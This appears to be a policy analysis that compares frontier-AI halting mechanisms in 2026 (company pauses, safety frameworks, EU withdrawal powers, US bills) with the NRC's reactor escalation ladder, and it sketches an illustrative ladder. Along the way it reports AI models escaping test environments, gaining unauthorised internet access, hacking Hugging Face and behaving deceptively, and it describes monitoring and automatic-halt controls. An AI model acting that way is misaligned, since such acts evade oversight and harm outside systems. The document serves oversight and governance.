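In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

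The lack of a definition of a covered model is the main obstacle to predicting a halt. The definition might be based on a published number, such as the computing power used in training, or on a classified assessment of what the model can do. A Tech Policy Press article pointed out that computing power is easy to measure and known before training starts, but is a poor measure of danger. Developers can stay just under a limit, more efficient methods achieve the same result with less computing power, and cheap additional training can give a finished model new abilities. The article recommended using a computing power limit only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities. The NRC screens inspection findings in a similar way, but any licensee can read its screening questions.

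### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, another AI company, and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

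OpenAI chose the length and scope of the two-week pause itself. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it had also stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one and let them resume under tighter controls. When it announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

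OpenAI also introduced a fixed rule for stopping individual jobs. Automated monitors check each step of a model's output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reported the same deadline. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

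OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, by which time the company had investigated and dealt with the gap. OpenAI's managers went well beyond the August rule, which required staff to pause only the suspicious activity.

During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. The developer would then have to justify continuing, so nobody would need to justify a halt. OpenAI described this as a goal and acknowledged that making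 such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company had barred internet access during this training.

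OpenAI set out its newer rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the monitoring system now alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most advanced research models also stops.

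An event like September's would therefore trigger an automatic stop, much as a pressure reading outside its limit shuts down a reactor. The company still decides whether to halt all frontier training afterwards, and for how long. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

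Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by the time it disclosed the pause around the end of August.

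Outsiders had no part in any of these company decisions and usually learned of them afterwards. California is trying to change that for OpenAI. EconoTimes reported in November that the state had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle models that become dangerously capable. Twelve companies issued one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed all twelve frameworks. They noted that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, for example through reporting requirements.

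The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

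This is the closest any of the three companies' frameworks comes to a published trigger for stopping, but OpenAI applies it to itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

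On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and the resulting restrictions were broadly what its framework called for. But the company did not present the two-week pause as an automatic result of crossing the threshold. It also cited the Hugging Face incident and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. By November, it rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity, and both were available to the public. The threshold led to stronger safeguards and some delay before release.

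OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under European and Californian law. It depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not use.

The original 2023 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the safeguards the company had ready. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The new version kept capability thresholds and promised regular risk reports and public safety goals. Under this version, the company's pause in summer 2026 was voluntary.

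Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company may make a model that has reached one of these levels generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case. The framework sets no level at which training must stop.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has an explicit legal power to take general-purpose AI models off the market, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, it may require the developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

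The Act sets a numerical threshold for closer oversight by presuming that a model has capabilities that could pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But no number of incidents or failed tests automatically leads to a withdrawal. The Commission acts where it considers a measure "necessary and appropriate", which gives it about as much discretion as the NRC has in deciding whether a plant belongs in Column 5.

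The European Commission's procedure is more predictable than the one the US government used in June. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. Before requiring a measure, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as the NRC can rely on a confirmatory action letter instead of an order. A developer that ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

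### From published triggers to case-by-case decisions

The table starts with the rules closest to a published trigger and ends with the decisions that depended most on officials' judgement.

| Case | Fixed and published in advance | Left to judgement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automatic pause, described in November 2026 | A research model reaches the internet | When to resume, and whether to stop other work | Published trigger |
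| OpenAI's 30-minute rule, August 2026 | Staff cannot rule out a serious alert in time | Whether the alert is false | Mostly published trigger |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | A description of the dangerous capability and a duty to have safeguards | Whether a model has reached it and which safeguards are enough | Between the two |
| Google DeepMind's capability levels | Descriptions of the levels and a review before release | Whether the safety case is adequate, and any halt to training | Between the two |
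| OpenAI's two-week pause, disclosed in August 2026 | The Critical threshold, which Astra might have reached | Length and scope | Between the two |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 edition | Capability thresholds and reporting duties | Whether to pause at all | Mostly case by case |
| OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A duty to pause suspicious activity | Stopping its most capable models as a group, and for how long | Mostly case by case |
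| Withdrawal under the AI Act | The Commission's powers and procedure | Whether withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Mostly case by case |
| US voluntary framework | An executive order, but no published criteria | Unknown outside the government and the companies it briefed | Cannot be placed until published |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | No duty to pause | When to stop and resume | Case by case |
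| GPT-5.6's limited release, June 2026 | Nothing specific | The request, the approved users and the end date | Case by case |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | General export control powers | The trigger, the scope and the conditions for lifting the controls | Case by case |

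## A fixed escalation ladder for AI against case-by-case halts

Several researchers and members of Congress want fixed rules for responding to dangerous AI systems, and some of them use nuclear regulation as their model. The NRC has run an escalation ladder for 26 years, so its record can help test the usual arguments for and against one.

### Proposals for triggers, tiers and a new regulator

The most common proposal is the if-then commitment, which requires a developer to have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and called such a capability a tripwire, for example the ability to replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2024) listed six candidate tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for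 AI*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these commitments are now a key part of developers' safety frameworks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) applies the idea to government agencies that use AI. Certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse would automatically trigger stricter controls, including suspension.

Other proposals would sort models or companies into tiers. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, wants the industry to agree on standard risk tiers, with public AI safety institutes supplying threat information that companies lack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would use computing power as the threshold for closer scrutiny and deny advanced chips to developers that refuse it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies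 publish AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, set its tiers by developer size when it appeared in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Most of these proposals use capability thresholds or hazard levels, which describe how much damage a model could do, while the Action Matrix tracks how well a licensee has been running a plant whose dangers the NRC already understands. Under these proposals, two developers with equally capable models would usually be in the same tier, even if one had let its models escape three times that year. The public-sector proposal is closest to the matrix because its triggers include patterns of incidents.

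Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. The newest group looks at domestic safety rules and treats agencies such as the NRC as possible models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a body like the NRC, ideally with five members. A rival model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the AI industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar.

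Congress has several bills that would let the government stop a model:

| Bill | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill, July 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security | In certain emergencies, if the system could cause "catastrophic harm" |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | If releasing the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or by emergency order |
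| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | If the model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describe the July bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three. Under all four bills, an official would have to judge how dangerous a model is before stopping it.

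### What a ladder is supposed to achieve

A developer that knows the triggers in advance can try to avoid them, but Anthropic did not have that chance in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a hurried 24 hours that began with Amazon's warning and ended with a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Reactor owners know their triggers in advance and do respond to them, though sometimes by contesting White findings instead of running their plants better.

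Under fixed triggers, two companies with the same problem should also get the same response. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but only asked OpenAI to limit a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether the difference reflected the danger. But using the same Action Matrix for all reactors did not guarantee equal treatment. NRC regions issued very different numbers of Green findings, and Davis-Besse looked good partly because inspectors spent less time there. This problem could be worse for AI because developers discover many of their own incidents, so the company with the best monitoring would report the most and climb the ladder fastest. The NRC's 2026 exception for White findings that licensees identify addresses a similar problem.

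A ladder also allows mild responses before harsh ones. Rasser's main complaint about June is that the government had only blunt tools. This slightly overstates the problem, since Commerce later let trusted partners use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Officials had a milder measure available but used the harshest one first. The best reactor evidence for starting early is Palo Verde, where repeated warnings eventually led the owner to replace its managers. The evidence on the other side is at least as good, since an NRC team found that the agency's failure to prompt early action had contributed to the decline of plants that reached Column 4. Mild steps were available for those plants, but the inputs that should have triggered them came too late.

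The strongest argument for a ladder from the events of June concerns political pressure. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models, and a senior official had called its chief executive a liar. Rasser argues that the government needed a structured process whether or not the June letter was retaliation. With a published trigger, officials would have had to name the input that justified the order, and their motives would have mattered less. Pressure can also prevent a halt. In 2001, the NRC drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse but never issued it, largely to limit the owner's costs.

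But with a ladder, some of the pressure moves to the people who write the rules. The NRC's 2026 revisions, for example, followed an executive order to reduce burdens. Sunstein would make an AI commission independent to protect it from politics, but he thinks Congress probably no longer has the constitutional authority to do so after recent Supreme Court decisions. The fallback is an unenforceable public promise by the president not to dismiss commissioners without cause. Still, pressure on a rule is easier to see than pressure on a single case. The commissioners who changed the columns had to vote and publish their reasons, and two of the five dissented on ending accumulation.

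That published record is a benefit in itself. The NRC posts each plant's inputs and column, so an outsider can work out that Pilgrim would be in Column 2 under today's criteria. Nobody can do the same for the June letter or the government's unpublished framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do.

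Officials could object that publishing the details of a security bypass would help attackers. The NRC has the same problem with security findings, so it discloses that a finding is above Green but withholds the exact colour and the details. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends a similar rule, under which any secrecy must be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later.

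### What a ladder can miss or get wrong

Any list of triggers will leave something out. The Action Matrix would probably have left out the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and the EU's AI Act already shows the same problem in AI. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* considers whether this covers the episode in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a sufficiently grave breach of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. So an incident that helped cause a two-week training pause and prompted a bill in Congress may not even have had to be reported. The European Commission has recognised the mismatch and tried to work around it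 in its guidelines.

Foreseen dangers are just as hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what a pause on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving the process of building AI) would prohibit. Developers already use coding agents on their training software. Lorica wonders whether that would count, or whether the agent would also have to run experiments and choose the best results. Lorica is openly sceptical of new regulation, but supporters of regulation need to answer the question too.

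This is a good argument against relying on a ladder alone, but it does little to show that a regulator shouldn't have one, because the NRC kept its general power to shut down a plant in any column of the Action Matrix.

The fastest halts come from fixed rules. Automatic protection stops a reactor in seconds, and OpenAI's monitoring now pauses a research model's work automatically if the model reaches the internet. Commerce, using its discretion, acted within about a day, whereas the NRC allows itself 255 days to grade a finding and took 23 months to send Pilgrim its action letter. The NRC takes this long because it has to decide how serious a problem was. A rule with a directly observable trigger avoids this delay.

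But few of AI's dangers are so easy to observe. Risk usually rises gradually, and a threshold divides it at a single point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thresholds inevitably favour whatever regulators can measure, even where the measurement captures only part of the risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a capability threshold alone cannot keep a system under control, and that a safe operating limit would also have to cover matters such as behaviour and governance. Even the NRC's much better measurements can be disputed. In the emergency generator example, a different assumption about when the generator broke moved the finding from Yellow to White.

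Some authors would delay fixed rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) favour avoiding heavy regulation for now and building up the government's ability to act later. Karnofsky (2024) took almost the opposite view. Because AI risk management is immature, he favoured releasing imperfect rules early and revising them often. The NRC did something similar in 2000, when it adopted the two-White threshold on an expert panel's judgement, but it took 15 years to revise that threshold.

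Companies will also try to satisfy the letter of a threshold rather than its purpose. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that developers have strong incentives to comply superficially because pausing is so expensive. *Catastrophic Liability* prefers safety cases to checklists partly for this reason. Reactor owners had similar incentives. Fort Calhoun's owner got a Yellow finding reduced to White, and the 2026 exception gives licensees a new reason to argue about who found a problem. The reactor record contains many such disputes, but no proof that owners routinely gamed their grades. Case-by-case halts have a similar problem, since companies lobby the officials who will decide.

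Finally, a regulator or company can loosen a threshold just when it starts to matter. The NRC raised the threshold for Column 3 in 2015 and again in 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Retroactive if-then commitments* illustrates the problem with tripwires that people would have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, but the industry did not stop.

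This is the most serious objection, because a promise that its author can withdraw may create false confidence. But a discretionary standard can loosen too, and nobody outside would notice. Critics know about the NRC's changes and Anthropic's because they can compare the new text with the old. The lesson is probably that it matters who can change the rules. A developer under competitive pressure can rewrite its own policy, whereas the NRC needed a vote of its commissioners.

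### Where the reactor analogy holds and where it breaks

In both nuclear power and AI, the company that operates the technology knows more about it than the regulator does and loses money when the technology is shut down. Disasters are rare, so the regulator has to learn from smaller failures. Good management matters as much as good design. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Application of a graded approach in regulating nuclear installations* (2021) describes matching regulatory effort to risk as essential for nuclear regulators generally, but the principle is not specific to reactors.

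Critics of the comparison, whom Hatz summarises, point out that AI is intangible, changes very fast and comes mainly from private companies, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since finding out that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also a lesson. The differences that matter most for a ladder are these:

| | Reactors | Frontier AI in 2026 | What a ladder would have to do |
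|---|---|---|---|
| Operating record | Decades of data on much the same plants | OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in June to GPT-6.2 by November | Assign steps to developers, whose habits outlast any model |
| Risk estimate | A model of how equipment failures lead to core damage | No accepted equivalent | Grade incidents by what happened |
| Evidence | At least two resident inspectors at every plant | Developers hold most of it | Put inspectors inside the companies |
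| Comparable cases | 95 reactors | A handful of leading developers | Accept that its thresholds start as guesses |
| Review | Every quarter | Several serious incidents in one summer | Act on provisional grades |
| Effect of a halt | The chain reaction stops, though the fuel still needs cooling | A hosted model goes offline, but published weights remain in circulation | Intervene before publication |

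The shortage of evidence is the easiest of these to fix. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would embed federal examiners in the companies, as at nuclear plants and large banks, and the SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by the developer is not equivalent to a resident inspector, who works for the NRC.

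No institution can recall a model's weights once they are published. Anyone who has them can remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, as Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment paper, and can run the model without the developer's help. The June letter worked because Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through Anthropic's own service. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter could have stopped new downloads from the company but not the use of copies people already had. The upper steps of a ladder are therefore useful only for models that a developer still controls, so the decisive step for an open-weight model is the one before release.

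Competition is another difference. When Pilgrim was in Column 4, no rival reactor became more dangerous as a result. An AI developer that stops may fall behind a less careful one, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral pause. A regulator that applies the same triggers to every domestic developer removes part of this problem, but it has no authority over foreign developers.

### An illustrative ladder for a frontier developer

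The ladder below is an illustration, not a proposal from any of the works cited here. It assumes a regulator with examiners inside each company and grades each incident by what happened:

- **Low:** One safeguard failed and another contained the problem. For example, a monitor stopped working for a day and nothing got past the other controls.
- **Moderate:** A model crossed a containment boundary, or a user got around the safeguards on a dangerous capability, with no known harm outside the company.
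- **High:** A model broke into outside systems or gave real help with weapons of mass destruction, someone stole model weights, or the developer lost control of a model.

Most of the examples of a high grade come from *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*. It recommends escalating such cases immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene.

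| Step | Inputs | Trigger | Response | Decision-maker | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Incident reports and regular examinations | No open incidents, or only low ones that the developer found and reported itself | Regular examinations and a public quarterly summary | None needed | Not applicable |
| 2. Extra check | Low incidents | One that the developer did not find and report | The developer explains the cause and examiners check the fix | Lead examiner | The fix passes the check |
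| 3. Partial stop | Low and moderate incidents | One moderate, or three low within 12 months that the developer missed | The developer stops the affected activity and an independent team inspects | Automatic, with a senior official confirming the scope within three days | The activity passes an independent test |
| 4. Development stop | Moderate and high incidents | Two moderate open at once, or one high | No frontier training or new releases, while existing services continue | A panel of senior officials | The developer meets written recovery terms |
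| 5. Full halt | All evidence, including management's conduct | The regulator no longer has reasonable assurance that the developer can or will control its models | An order stopping training, internal use and public service | The commission, by vote, with published reasons | The commission finds that assurance has returned |

The commission could go directly to Step 5 from any other step, as the NRC can. The rule of three low incidents restores the kind of accumulation that the NRC abolished in May 2026, because counts of minor findings gave some indication of which plants would later decline. The choice of three is not based on data.

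In the June case, examiners would first have had to confirm that the bypass worked. If they had, it would have counted as a moderate incident and put Anthropic in Step 3. The affected activity was finding and exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic could have blocked such requests reliably, both models could have stayed online for everything else. If not, Step 3 would have taken them offline, much as the letter did, but Anthropic would have known the reason and what test it had to pass.

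The ladder does not settle what to do while the claim is still unconfirmed, as it was when Commerce acted. It also does not consider who is using a model, although Commerce's stated concern was foreign access. And it ignores fault. If an AI regulator copied the NRC's rule that only a licensee's own failures get a colour, an unforeseeable bypass would not count, however dangerous it was. Without that rule, nearly every developer would be in Step 3 if users can get around most models' safeguards with enough effort.

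OpenAI's September pause gives a different result because of the Hugging Face hack in July. The hack was a high incident, so OpenAI would already have been in Step 4, with no frontier training until it met the regulator's terms. If it had not met them by 20 September, the research model that got onto the internet might not have been running. If it had met them, the new incident would have been moderate, and Step 3 would have required OpenAI to stop only the affected work. OpenAI in fact stopped training and evaluating all of its most capable models for 11 days.

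The table doesn't show whether that wider pause was necessary. Someone has to judge whether one configuration error suggests others, the kind of question an NRC team spends weeks on at a Column 4 plant. The ladder also depends on the regulator finding out about incidents. In its letter, ARI complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

If examiners also graded Anthropic's two test incidents that summer as moderate, and both were open at once, two of the leading American developers could have been in Step 4 at about the same time. By comparison, about 2% of reactors were in Column 4 in an average quarter during the Action Matrix's first decade. Either the illustrative thresholds are too strict, or a general stop was warranted in the summer of 2026. The reactor data are not enough to decide which, because serious findings are rare in that industry.

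### Three designs for the halt itself

The most predictable design would tie the halt to a numerical limit. Simon Fraser University's *Companion Website* takes this idea from Canadian reactor regulation, under which a plant may not operate if its estimated probability of severe core damage is above a limit such as 10⁻⁵. In the AI version, regulators would ask whether the probability of losing control is below a set value, rather than whether a model is safe. CFG, a European think tank, found that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and then require companies to show that they meet that standard.

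The trouble is the demonstration. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years of operation, its yearly rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For a limit of 10⁻⁵:

3/*n* = 10⁻⁵, so *n* = 300,000 years

The 95 American reactors would need more than 3,000 years to accumulate that record. Nuclear regulators instead build the estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which fail often enough to count. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and failure rates for a large AI model, so nobody could check whether a model met a precise limit on the probability of losing control. Factual triggers, such as a model reaching the internet, avoid this problem, but they are better suited to stopping a single job than to closing a company's whole programme.

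The NRC's own design fixes the lower steps and leaves the last one to judgement. A third design would leave every halt to officials but require them to publish reasons and let the order expire unless they renew it. Three cases bring out the differences:

| Design | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Davis-Besse, late 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trigger for the halt | No halt, unless someone had measured the risk | No halt from a risk limit, but an immediate one from a factual trigger | No halt, because every grade was Green |
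| Fixed lower steps, judged last step | A partial stop once examiners confirmed the bypass | At least a partial stop | Officials could order a halt, and chose not to |
| Discretion with reasons and a time limit | A halt with a public explanation and an end date | A halt only if officials knew and decided to act | Officials could order a halt, and would not have had to explain why they did not |

Discretion with duties is the easiest option to set up because it needs no measurements or grading system. It would have fixed much of what critics disliked about the government's approach in June, which Representative Don Beyer called "haphazard", according to ARLnow's *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled* (2026). But a duty to justify halts restrains only officials who want to act. It doesn't address reluctance to act, which was the failure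 at Davis-Besse. A time limit could make this problem worse if an order lapsed before the developer had fixed the fault.

The NRC's design deals with a regulator's reluctance to act a little better. Every quarter, the agency must consider whether to go further with a plant in Column 4 and record its decision. A stronger rule for AI could require the regulator to publish its reasons for not halting a developer in Step 4. Otherwise, the last step could go unused for decades, as Column 5 has, without the public knowing why.

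The SAFE AI Act would produce the second and third designs in sequence. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the bill provides for due process. For those 18 months, that threshold and the due process provision would be the main protection against another letter like the one in June.
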